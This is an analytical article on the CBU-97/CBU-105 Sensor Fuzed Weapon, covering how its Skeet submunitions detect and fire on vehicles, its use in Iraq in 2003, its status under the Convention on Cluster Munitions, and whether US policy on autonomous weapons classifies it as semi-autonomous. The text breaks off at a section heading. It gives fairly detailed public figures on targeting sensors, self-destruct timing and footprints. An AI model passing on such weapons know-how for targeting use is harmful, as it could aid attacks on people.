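# The CBU-97 Sensor Fuzed Weapon and the definition of autonomous weapons

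## How the weapon works, its fielding and its use in Iraq

The CBU-97 Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American cluster bomb that spreads forty small projectiles over a battlefield, each with a sensor that sets off its warhead when it detects a vehicle below. Textron Systems developed the bomb with the US Air Force, which fielded it in the 1990s, well before governments began to discuss autonomous weapons. The people who drop it choose an area, and the sensors determine which vehicles in that area it hits, so any definition of an autonomous weapon has to make clear whether it includes this bomb.

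A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and releases smaller explosives called submunitions. Most submunitions cannot detect a target. They scatter over an area, and many fail to explode on landing. Human Rights Watch explains in *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) that these duds can kill and injure people for years afterwards, as landmines do. That harm is the main reason the 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions for its parties.

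The Air Force's common CBU-87 holds 202 simple bomblets. Human Rights Watch noted in an analysis of an Air Force purchase request that the Sensor Fuzed Weapon has the same canister but contains ten much larger cylinders, the BLU-108s. Each BLU-108 releases four Skeets, puck-shaped projectiles that carry the sensor and the warhead. Textron does not count the Skeets as submunitions, but the arms specialist Jenzen-Jones (2021) does in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*. That usage seems more natural, since the Skeet is the part that attacks the target.

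### One attack, from release to impact

Before an aircraft drops the weapon, enemy vehicles have to be found, either by the aircrew or by a controller on the ground who passes the target to them. Between them they decide whether to attack, how many bombs to use and where to aim. They know roughly what is in the target area, such as a column of tanks on a road, but only as of the last time anyone looked.

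A plain CBU-97 falls unguided, so its accuracy depends on how the crew flies and when they release it. The CBU-105 is the same bomb with a tail kit, the Wind Corrected Munitions Dispenser. The aircraft gives the kit position data before release, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the kit then steers the falling canister by inertial guidance, correcting for wind. The kit does not help find vehicles. Jenzen-Jones puts its circular error probable, the distance from the aim point within which about half the bombs land, at 26 metres. That is close enough for a canister whose contents will search an area hundreds of metres long, whereas a single-warhead bomb that landed 26 metres from a tank might well leave it working.

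After releasing the bomb, the crew has no further decisions to make about it. Jenzen-Jones classes munitions of this type as "fire-and-forget", meaning that after deployment the submunitions select and engage targets automatically within set parameters.

An explosive charge first separates the canister's panels, and a gas bag then pushes out five BLU-108s from the forward bay, followed by five from the aft bay. Each BLU-108 is a cylinder 79 centimetres long that weighs 29 kilograms. A small parachute and then a larger one slow the cylinder and bring it upright. *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, the fiscal 1998 report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes a rocket motor that fires at a preset height sensed by a radar altimeter. By then the parachute has gone and the four Skeets have swung out from the cylinder's sides. The motor stops the descent, spins the cylinder and drives it back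 upwards, and the Skeets fly off over the target area. Timers and the altimeter control all of these steps, which happen in the same way whether or not any targets are present.

A Skeet is 127 millimetres across and 95 millimetres deep, and it weighs 3.4 kilograms. It cannot steer. It flies in an arc while spinning with a wobble, which sweeps its sensor's line of sight across the ground below. According to the test office's report for fiscal 2004, also titled *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, the projectiles scan the area under their flight path, and an electronic pulse detonates the charge when the sensor detects a valid target. The sensor therefore controls whether and when the warhead fires, but not where the Skeet goes, and a tank that stays outside the strip of ground under a Skeet's path is safe from that Skeet. Human Rights Watch's wording in its purchasing analysis, that infrared sensors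 "guide" the Skeets to armored targets, is misleading.

Engineers decided what counts as a valid target long before the flight. Jenzen-Jones explains that an object must produce a signal matching the target profiles programmed into the munition. His example is another weapon, the BONUS artillery shell made by BAE Systems Bofors and Nexter. Its submunition measures an object's shape by laser and its heat by infrared, and rejects anything that is too high, too low or too wide, or has a heat signature outside the profile. The later model of the Skeet combines the same two kinds of measurement.

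A match of this sort identifies the type of object but not its owner. Jenzen-Jones reports that the latest Russian submunitions of this class can work with a system that distinguishes friend from foe, whereas the only sensors listed for the Skeet are infrared and laser. He also cautions that older sensor-fuzed submunitions still in service have a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but he does not say whether the Skeet is one of these older models. These limits matter little if the crew knows that the only vehicles on a road are enemy tanks. But if a bus is driving behind the tanks, the crew's choice of area no longer protects it, and its safety depends on how well the stored profile excludes buses.

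When the signal matches, the charge explodes behind a copper dish and folds it into a slug, known as an explosively formed penetrator. Such slugs typically travel at more than 2 kilometres per second and can pierce armor from tens or even hundreds of metres away. The Skeet fires from above because a tank's armor is usually thinnest on top. In the warhead that Jenzen-Jones describes, sixteen smaller dents around the central dish form smaller projectiles, which widen the lethal area against trucks and against people near the vehicle, whether or not the sensor detected those people.

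### When no target appears

A Skeet that finds no target is designed to destroy itself either 8 seconds after launch or at about 15 metres above the ground, according to Jenzen-Jones, who draws on Textron's material. If both triggers fail, the battery runs down, which Textron says leaves the Skeet "inert within minutes" of landing. Specialists call the first safeguard self-destruction, because a separate mechanism blows the item up, and the second self-deactivation, because the item stays whole but permanently loses a component it needs to fire. Jenzen-Jones cautions that such mechanisms reduce the chance that someone sets off a dud by disturbing it but do not make the dud inherently safe.

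Another safeguard applies at the start of the flight. The BLU-108 has to spin at the correct rate before it can release the Skeets, and each Skeet must itself spin fast enough to arm. If a BLU-108 fails and hits the ground in one piece, its four Skeets should therefore be unarmed. Jenzen-Jones attributes this account of arming to an interview with a confidential source.

The 8-second limit also caps how long a Skeet can search. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 110 metres in that time, so traffic can enter or leave a Skeet's path during the search. The canister's fall and the parachute descent add to the delay between the crew's last decision and the shot.

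Public descriptions commonly give the footprint, the ground that one bomb's Skeets search, as about 1,500 by 500 feet (460 by 150 metres). That is about 7 hectares, or ten football pitches. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a smaller figure of 1,200 by 500 feet, or 5.6 hectares. Both figures are best read as nominal, since the real pattern presumably varies with the speed and height of release. Divided equally among forty Skeets, 7 hectares is a patch about 42 metres square for each.

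### Infrared only, then infrared and laser

The designation "CBU-105" means that a bomb has the tail kit, but it does not indicate which sensor the Skeets carry. The Air Force changed the sensor under a separate program, and that difference matters for any argument about what the Skeet can recognize.

The first Skeets had only a passive infrared sensor, which detected heat from below without emitting a signal. The fiscal 2004 report describes it as a "two-color" sensor, which compares infrared in two wavelength bands. In the 1998 description, the projectile detects a vehicle's infrared signature and the penetrator then "fires at the heat source". The sensor could not directly measure an object's height.

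In 1996 the Air Force began an improvement program that added a laser range finder. The laser detects the jump in height at a vehicle's edge, so the later Skeet can check for a vehicle's shape as well as its heat. The motives DOT&E recorded were military: better performance against cooler targets and countermeasures, a better aim point on the vehicle, and a wider set of targets. The program also changed the warhead to work better against softer vehicles, and raised the height at which the rocket motor fires so that the Skeets would cover more ground. Textron told Flight International that in its first test the improved bomb scored four times as many hits as the existing one and covered nearly twice the area, though this is the manufacturer's summary of a single test. DOT&E later judged that the improved version had met all its requirements in fiscal 2002.

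The laser may help protect civilians because it adds a second measurement that the Skeet can use to reject an object. But the same upgrade also widened the range of intended targets. A sensor that can detect a cool vehicle can also detect a cool civilian vehicle, unless its shape rules it out.

### From Cold War design to service

Cold War planners wanted the CBU-97 to let fighter-bombers, flying low to stay under radar, stop Soviet tank columns in a single pass. The Pentagon authorized production in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1998, its test office listed a planned total of 5,084 bombs at about $400,000 each.

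Accounts of when the weapon "entered service" differ, mostly because they are based on different milestones. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* gives 2007 as the last year the US budgeted money for new cluster munitions of any kind. Textron kept making the bomb for foreign customers until 2016.

| Date | What it marks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Patents for the submunitions | Jenzen-Jones |
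| 1985 | Start of full-scale development | DOT&E |
| About 1990 | First flight | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| March 1992 | Approval of low-rate production | DOT&E |
| June 1996 | Decision on full-rate production | DOT&E |
| 1997 | Initial operational capability | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| January 2001 | Approval to produce the laser version | *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)* |
| April 2001 | First tail-kit retrofits, which turn CBU-97s into CBU-105s | *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)* |
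| 2007 | Last US budget for new cluster munitions | Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor |

The best single fielding date for the CBU-97 is 1997, when it reached initial operational capability, meaning that the first units could use it. Other sources give 1993 for the CBU-97 and the early 2010s for the CBU-105. The early 2010s date cannot be right for the US Air Force, which dropped CBU-105s in combat in 2003.

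A test report of May 1996 found the early bomb effective only from low altitude, in level flight or a shallow dive. That suited the original plan, but it would have kept crews within reach of guns and short-range missiles. The tail kit was the remedy, but in 1998 the test office reported that some canisters had opened too early at high altitude, probably because of the proximity fuze, and that performance problems with the new laser sensor were delaying the program. Early opening could also weaken the crew's control over the attack, which consists of choosing where the Skeets will search, because a canister that opens at the wrong height may put them somewhere else.

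### Iraq, 2003

The weapon was first used in combat during the invasion of Iraq. Burnham's *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*, an Air Force news story, reports that on April 2 B-52 bombers dropped six CBU-105s on a column of Iraqi tanks heading south out of Baghdad and destroyed the tanks. AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003), a dispatch dated April 2, quotes US Central Command as saying the drop took place at 5:15 pm on Tuesday, which was April 1. The earlier date is more likely because it comes with a time of day, and Burnham may have used the date of the announcement. The six bombs carried 240 Skeets. Neither account gives the number of tanks, so there is no way to work out how many Skeets found a tank.

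The better-known episode came later that month near Kirkuk, in the north. American and Kurdish troops advancing on the city met heavy resistance from armored vehicles, artillery, trucks and soldiers spread along a four-kilometre ridgeline. Senior Master Sergeant John Knight, an air controller attached to an Army Special Forces unit, called in air support that included 16 CBU-105s. Knight later said that within about five minutes they had destroyed more enemy forces and vehicles than 16 ordinary bombs, guided or unguided, could have.

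Jenzen-Jones takes this account from Textron's 2006 publicity. Knight was there and was describing his own request, which gives the account some weight, but Textron chose what to print, and the account as Jenzen-Jones relays it doesn't include a count of vehicles hit. The scale is at least plausible, since 16 footprints of 460 metres laid end to end would stretch for about 7 kilometres, more than enough to cover the ridge with overlap. The episode also shows how broad the human decision can be. Knight asked for weapons to cover a ridge full of enemy forces and did not have to assign a bomb to each vehicle, which was much of the weapon's appeal.

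The best figures from a source other than Textron are in Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Used in the Air War*, a December 2003 appendix based on the US Air Force's tally of April 30 that year. They are therefore not independent of the US military. The appendix lists 88 CBU-105s, carrying 3,520 Skeets, and no CBU-97s. The tally has no breakdown by place, so it is consistent with 16 bombs at Kirkuk but cannot confirm them. Together the two known strikes account for 22 of the 88 bombs, or a quarter. The CBU-105 was a small part of the air campaign, for which the same appendix lists 1,276 American and British cluster bombs containing almost 248,000 submunitions.

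The tally lists the CBU-105's guidance as the tail kit plus infrared, and Burnham describes bombs that sense engine heat. Neither settles whether the Skeets used in Iraq also had the laser. Production of the laser version had been approved two years earlier, but the Air Force was also fitting tail kits to older stock.

Nobody appears to have published a ground count of duds among the 3,520 Skeets dropped in Iraq. Human Rights Watch estimated the duds there by applying a general rate of 5 percent to cluster munitions of all types, and noted that real rates vary with the type of bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine states that the CBU-105 met a Pentagon standard of less than 1 percent. A rate of 1 percent would mean about 35 dud Skeets in Iraq, and 5 percent would mean 176. The physical evidence of how Skeets fail in war comes from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition later used the bomb.

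### Reports of American use since 2003

Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the Pentagon has used "the weapons" in combat only once since 2003. The phrase refers to cluster munitions in general, so it is poor evidence that the CBU-97 was used a second time. The claim is consistent with Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026), which dates the last use of any cluster munition in US operations to 2009.

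That statement dates from early February 2026, a few weeks before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On April 4, Central Command released photographs of F-16 fighters carrying cluster dispensers. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identifies them as CBU-89s, which scatter mines. An analyst for the Open Source Munitions Portal, a public archive of weapon images, cautions that several cluster munitions share this family of casings and that the parts of the tail that would reveal a guidance kit are out of view.

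The Aviationist bases its argument partly on the rack under the wing, which takes unguided bombs. The guided version of the mine dispenser needs a different rack. The CBU-105 has the same tail kit as that guided version, so the same reasoning should exclude it, but would not exclude an unguided CBU-97. Stronger evidence comes from photographs that had appeared online a week before the release, showing American anti-tank mines of the type the CBU-89 carries scattered in southern Iran.

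The Cluster Munition Coalition's annual survey, published in September 2026, mentions possible but unconfirmed American use of cluster munitions, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Nicolo Scarpat, a policy researcher, told The National in *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) that the survey's team could not verify claims that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran. None of these reports names the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, so Iraq in 2003 remains its only documented use by American forces. The Air Force still has the bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon is keeping its existing cluster weapons for deterrence on the Korean Peninsula, while the Air Force gradually brings in replacements that scatter fragments and contain no explosive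 submunitions.

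## How the Convention on Cluster Munitions treats it

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The United States is not a party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), it did not take part in the negotiations, and in 2009 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said the treaty's terms were not fully consistent with American security interests.

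The convention defines cluster munitions in general terms, without naming particular weapons, and excludes some munitions whose submunitions find their own targets. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon comes close enough to that exclusion that Textron has argued it should not count as a cluster munition.

### Five conditions

Article 2(2) defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) excludes munitions that meet five conditions meant "to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

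A munition that fails any one of the exemption's conditions remains banned. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the exemption as if single-target detection or an electronic safeguard were enough, and concludes that it "seemingly permits" sensor-fuzed submunitions in general. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon would be legal under that reading.

Jenzen-Jones worked through the conditions for several weapons, including two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the BONUS.

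| Condition | Sensor Fuzed Weapon | One BLU-108 released alone | SMArt 155 | BONUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No (40) | Yes (4) | Yes (2) | Yes (2) |
| Each over 4 kg | No (3.4 kg) | No (3.4 kg) | Yes (6–7 kg) | Yes (6.5 kg) |
| Each designed for a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
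| Result | Banned | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |

The bomb's Skeets are slightly too light to meet the convention's limits, and it carries far too many of them. Textron could perhaps have made each Skeet 600 grams heavier. But because Skeets come in fours, a legal bomb could hold only two BLU-108s instead of ten, which would defeat much of its purpose.

The single-target condition is the most doubtful of the three that the Skeet meets. The Skeet's sensor responds to one object, but Jenzen-Jones notes that its smaller penetrators may hit others. The self-deactivation condition is easier to satisfy, since the treaty requires only that an essential component, such as a battery, be irreversibly exhausted. During the negotiations, Norway (2008) proposed a stricter definition that would have required the remaining object to be "safe to handle". The Skeet might well have failed that requirement,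 since a deactivated dud is not inherently safe.

### Is the BLU-108 the submunition?

Textron's terminology suggests a different answer. If the BLU-108 is the submunition and the Skeets are only its warheads, the bomb releases ten submunitions of 29 kilograms each. They exceed the treaty's 20-kilogram ceiling, so the bomb would fall outside the definition from the start and nobody would need to check the five conditions. (It would fail them anyway, since ten is not fewer than ten.)

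Jenzen-Jones bases his reply on Article 2(3), which defines an explosive submunition as a munition that a cluster munition releases so that it can perform its task, and that works by detonating an explosive charge before, on or after impact. The Skeet fits this definition. The BLU-108 has explosive bolts, but they only release the Skeets. He doubts that the definition covers this use of explosives, since a canister of propaganda leaflets may also need a small charge to open it. He therefore classes the BLU-108 as a cluster munition in its own right, because it releases explosive submunitions lighter than 20 kilograms.

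One weakness in this reply is that the two definitions are circular. The convention defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions, and an explosive submunition as one that a cluster munition releases. A draft from Germany (2008) avoided this by referring to munitions that separate from a "parent munition". But the circularity applies equally to every cluster bomb, so it gives no special reason to exempt this one.

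The rival reading would also let a manufacturer escape the ban by packing hundreds of simple bomblets into 25-kilogram canisters and loading the canisters into a bomb, which few of the treaty's supporters could accept. Jenzen-Jones's reading prevents this and fits the text better.

On his reading, the convention would also ban a BLU-108 dropped by itself, an option that some American proposals have examined. It would carry only four Skeets, well under the limit of ten, but each would still be too light. The weapon would be legal if each Skeet weighed just over 4 kilograms.

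### Similar sensors, different results

The two artillery shells find targets in much the same way as the Skeet. SMArt 155's submunitions descend by parachute and search with infrared sensors and millimetre-wave radar. BONUS submunitions have small wings instead of a parachute and can scan their search area in under four seconds.

The Convention treats the two weapons differently because of the number and weight of their warheads, not the amount of ground they search. Jenzen-Jones gives SMArt 155 a search area of 35,000 square metres, about half the nominal footprint of a Sensor Fuzed Weapon, although the shell has two warheads and the bomb has forty.

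The Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb carries sensor-fuzed submunitions of about 17 kilograms each. The treaty bans the bomb because it holds fifteen of them. A Russian rocket carries five submunitions of the same model, and Jenzen-Jones concludes that the treaty permits it, although he had not confirmed that the submunitions have the required self-deactivating feature. If they do, the submunition's legality under the treaty depends on how many of them one weapon carries.

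### How the exclusion came about

In the Oslo Declaration of February 2007, governments committed to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Under that wording, states could argue that some types caused no such harm. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that the "Like-minded" states, including Britain, France and Germany, wanted to exclude some types from the ban, while the "Tee-total" states, including Mexico, Zambia and Costa Rica, wanted no exclusions.

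Sensor fuzing was one of several proposed grounds for an exclusion. Human Rights Watch (2008) opposed a broad exemption at a preparatory conference in Wellington in February 2008, citing Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal expert. King had noted that the "point target" such a weapon homes in on could easily be a civilian vehicle. He also warned that a loose exemption would allow future weapons with worse accuracy and many more submunitions. Human Rights Watch wanted governments to bear the burden of proving that sensor-fuzed weapons did not cause unacceptable harm.

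The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. Germany's draft, dated the same day, already contained most of the eventual exclusion: a limit on the number of submunitions (with the number left blank), a point target for each, self-destruction and self-deactivation. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition, asked supporters of each proposed exclusion to defend it on humanitarian grounds, often with King in the room to give a technical opinion. According to UNIDIR, many delegates knew that most of the proposals were attempts by states to keep weapons they already owned.

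Negotiators soon agreed that no single feature should be enough to exclude a weapon from the ban. Disarmament Insight's *Dublin no hysteria over criteria yet* (2008), a blog post written during the talks, observes that supporters of a total ban ended up defending a limit on the number of submunitions that they had disliked on its own, because each added condition narrowed the exclusion. MacKay's text at the end of the first week set the limit at fewer than ten submunitions but had no weight requirement.

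Norway proposed both a minimum and a maximum weight. France backed these limits, partly because a maximum would keep its APACHE runway-attack weapon out of the ban. The 20-kilogram maximum, on which the rival reading of the BLU-108 depends, therefore owes a good deal to French concern about an unrelated weapon. According to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), the International Committee of the Red Cross supported the minimum as a way to "future-proof" the treaty, so that states could not make up for the limit on numbers by other means.

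Governments were still divided at that session, on 26 May. Germany wanted to ban munitions that attack areas and allow those that attack point targets. Sweden supported concrete criteria, including weight. Finland opposed limits on number and weight because they ignored future technology. Costa Rica, Mexico, Zambia and others wanted to delete the exclusion, and Iraq, an observer, agreed, arguing that no weapon is completely accurate or reliable.

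Some governments had a national interest in the definition. Germany produced SMArt 155, and Sweden and France produced BONUS. But the definition also banned weapons that these governments or their allies had hoped to keep, including Sweden's BK-90 cluster bomb. The campaigners' negotiators considered the narrow exclusion a major success, while many of their colleagues outside the negotiations thought it broke the campaign's promise of "NO exceptions".

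UNIDIR reports that Textron sent representatives to brief researchers and campaigners, arguing that the Sensor Fuzed Weapon attacked individual targets and had several safeguards to make a failed Skeet inert. The weapon does have these features, and three of the five conditions reflect them. The convention still bans the bomb because it does not meet the limits on the number and weight of submunitions.

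The conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, presented the final compromise on 28 May. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) reports that he told delegates the compromise banned every cluster munition ever used in armed conflict. That was wrong if "cluster munition" has its ordinary technical meaning. American forces had fired 108 SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003, each with two sensor-fuzed submunitions, and Jenzen-Jones finds that SADARM meets all five conditions for exclusion from the treaty's definition of a cluster munition. The statement is true under that definition, but it then claims much less.

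### Are the limits arbitrary?

Spain called the limit on numbers "an arbitrary figure" in the 26 May debate, though it had an interest in the matter because it was trying to exempt submunitions with electronic fuzes. Critics have continued to make the complaint since the conference. Jenzen-Jones quotes a 2009 assessment by McGrath that neither number nor weight can be shown to prevent indiscriminate area effects or reduce the danger from duds. The Lexington Institute, an American think tank, complained that European governments had protected their newest weapons while the criteria outlawed every cluster bomb in the US arsenal, including those designed to pose little danger to civilians.

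The exact figures are hard to defend, and no delegate in the record of that session explains why the limit should be ten rather than eight or twelve. But an arbitrary limit can still have a sensible purpose. Britain, citing the president of the Red Cross committee, listed use "in massive numbers" among the main problems with cluster munitions, alongside inaccuracy and unreliability. A cap on the number of submunitions in each munition is directly relevant to the problem of massive numbers. Britain also argued for precise criteria because otherwise each government would decide for itself which of its weapons were acceptable.

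How much the cap on submunitions helps depends on how many more munitions armies fire to compensate. If 1 percent of the submunitions in every weapon failed, one Sensor Fuzed Weapon would leave an average of 0.4 duds and one BONUS shell 0.02. But an army that fired twenty shells to replace the bomb would leave the same average of 0.4 duds. Jenzen-Jones expects that users may need more munitions to get the same effect, which would create more chances for inaccurate delivery or operator error.

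Cost is one reason to doubt that they would replace every warhead. He gives a 2002 estimate of $25,000 to $35,000 for a BONUS shell, so twenty would have cost $500,000 to $700,000, compared with about $400,000 for the bomb in the Pentagon's 1998 figures. The total for SMArt 155 would have been at least $1 million. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different years and contracts, but they suggest that the limit makes it more expensive to saturate an area.

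The minimum weight is harder to justify in this case. A 4.1-kilogram Skeet would not obviously be safer for civilians than a 3.4-kilogram one. The minimum does discourage manufacturers from filling small munitions with miniature submunitions, which seems to have been the Red Cross committee's aim. The convention would ban the full bomb even without the minimum weight, because the bomb exceeds the limit on the number of submunitions.

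Some campaigners thought the treaty might prohibit even weapons that pass the test. UNIDIR explains that they could use the introductory words about area effects and duds to argue that a munition meeting every technical condition could still fall under the ban if it caused those effects. The final wording keeps a similar link between the conditions and the effects. Austria and Jamaica, both unhappy with the exclusion, accepted it partly because later conferences could review it.

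### The American test: how many fail?

The United States judges cluster munitions by how often their submunitions fail, a criterion that the Dublin negotiators rejected. In June 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, with no waivers. In November 2017 it dropped the deadline, and commanders may now approve the use of less reliable stock. New purchases must either meet the 1 percent standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

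Although the treaty banned the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the Congressional Research Service lists both versions as meeting the standard. Flight International described it as the only area weapon in the US inventory that did.

A similar standard governs exports. Two US senators wrote to the Dublin conference, in a letter that UNIDIR reproduces, that a law signed in 2007 had prohibited exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent. The version in the 2010 appropriations act also requires sales agreements to limit use to clearly defined military targets, away from places where civilians are known to be present or normally live. These rules barred exports of most American cluster munitions but not of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

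The act counts submunitions that remain unexploded "after arming", so if a BLU-108 crashes intact, its four unarmed Skeets, a tenth of the bomb's load, might not count as failures. Anyone who finds the cylinder still has four explosive charges to deal with, even if they are less likely to go off than armed ones.

The *Norwegian statement on compliance* (2012) responds to arms-industry representatives who had claimed that a particular munition should not count as a cluster munition because it left very few duds. Norway replied that governments had considered failure rates before the Dublin conference and rejected them as a criterion, and that the way submunitions arm or disperse was equally irrelevant. The statement names no company or weapon, but its reasoning also applies directly to Textron's case for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

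### Yemen and the reliability claims

A failure rate measured in tests may not hold in combat. The Congressional Research Service notes that soft ground, vegetation and damage after release can produce duds, even among submunitions with a self-deactivating feature. John Knight, the air controller who called in the bombs near Kirkuk, later said the CBU-105 had "a zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones rejects that figure, citing evidence from real-world use.

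Some of that evidence comes from Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition began its military operation in March 2015. Jenzen-Jones reproduces a Human Rights Watch photograph of a Skeet found near al-Amar that year. A Skeet that fires or self-destructs blows itself apart, so one that is still recognizable on the ground has probably failed or never armed. A single photograph can disprove a failure rate of zero, but it is little evidence of whether the rate is below 1 percent. To show that with 95 percent confidence, searchers would have to account for about 300 Skeets, the contents of seven or eight bombs, and find no duds.

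Bomb disposal specialists who had handled the weapon's unexploded submunitions told Jenzen-Jones that these were "orders of magnitude safer" than other types. That is a significant point in Textron's favor, although the specialists are anonymous and were comparing the danger of each dud, not the number of duds. Safer duds are also easier for armed groups to collect, which lets them reuse the warheads.

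Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2017) notes that the coalition's cluster munition attacks became less frequent between mid-2016 and mid-2017, after a public outcry and widespread condemnation. Its count covers all types of cluster munition, so it does not show when the coalition last dropped a Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

### The end of production

By 2014 Textron had supplied more than 7,900 of the bombs to the US Air Force and foreign customers, according to a company fact book cited by Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign against financing cluster munition producers. The list of foreign buyers is less certain. Wikiwand's *CBU-97 Sensor Fuzed Weapon*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists orders from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Oman, Turkey, India, Singapore and South Korea.

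Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon shortly before the treaty's parties met in Geneva on 5 September 2016. The campaign's report on the decision, *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, cites research that 49 financial institutions had about $12.4 billion invested in the company. The Wikipedia article attributes the decision to low demand and international controversy. Deliveries continued after the announcement. The British Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) cites a report of 29 November 2017 that Textron had recently made its last delivery.

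## Whether a human selects the target under the US definition

US policy on autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, while the Convention on Cluster Munitions classifies a weapon mainly by its design. The Pentagon set out its policy in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Neither version names the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, so classifying it requires applying the directive's general definitions.

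### Two overlapping definitions

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar panel must approve them again before fielding, while semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process.

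The Skeet seems to meet the first definition, because nobody intervenes after the crew releases the bomb and the sensor determines which vehicle a Skeet fires at. But it could fall under the second, because that definition includes "specific target groups". A crew that attacks a column of tanks has arguably selected the whole column, even though it has not decided which tank each Skeet will hit.

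A weapon can meet the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon, because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its users intend it to do. The approval rules give priority to intention, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review unless it has a mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously.

Two examples in the directive support calling the bomb semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and time its own shot if an operator controls the selection. The category also includes "fire and forget" homing munitions that find their target after launch, if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only targets an operator has selected are in the sensor's view.

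The main definitions barely changed in 2023 from those in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The more important change was a new definition of a specific target group as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not qualify. A column of tanks that the crew has found therefore fits the definition almost word for word, but "any tanks on this road" does not.

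The revision also slightly weakens the case by rewording the definition of "target selection". In 2012 the term meant the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. It now means the "identification" of a target for engagement, which is closer to what a Skeet does when it matches a signal to a stored profile. The drafters probably did not mean to reclassify existing weapons. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision mostly clarified the review process, and Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, agreed that it was not a radical change.

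The review process reveals little about how the Pentagon classifies the bomb. According to Human Rights Watch, an official at a January 2023 briefing for civil society was asked whether any weapon had undergone senior review, and he said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". The Sensor Fuzed Weapon was also already in service when the Pentagon began requiring a review before fielding.

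The wording may change again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that month with concerns about a rapid revision, including any that would limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

### The case for a human in the loop

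Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). In a paper with the political scientist Michael Horowitz he discussed the Sensor Fuzed Weapon by name. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, put it among weapons with a human "in the loop", meaning that a person decides which specific targets to engage. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

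1. What makes a weapon autonomous is that it chooses its own specific targets. A sophisticated sensor is not enough, and neither is the crew's inability to recall the weapon.
2. A person can choose a specific group of targets without assigning a munition to each member.
3. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is in the air too briefly, and searches too small an area, to go looking for vehicles.
4. The crew must therefore know which group of vehicles it is attacking, or the bomb is useless.
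5. So a person has chosen the targets, and the weapon is semi-autonomous.

They also argue more generally that a definition that captures large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", because it misses what is new. Campaigners worry about future weapons, and most people in the debate assume that autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, do not exist yet.

The third and fourth steps are factual claims that are a little too strong. Scharre and Horowitz say that the weapon cannot search an area of several kilometres. That is true of one bomb, but the sixteen dropped near Kirkuk could together have searched a strip that long. Dropping that many on a forest that might contain tanks would not be useless if the tanks were there, but the expense gives a crew good reason to find them first.

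They also describe the Skeets as homing on tanks, although a Skeet cannot steer. This mistake does not weaken their argument much, because a projectile that cannot steer has even less freedom than the homing missiles they compare it with.

The general argument could be criticized as circular, since whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. But Scharre and Horowitz's definition does not exclude every existing weapon. They accept that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can select and engage incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, and they count a few weapons as fully autonomous.

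### Eight seconds and nearly three hours

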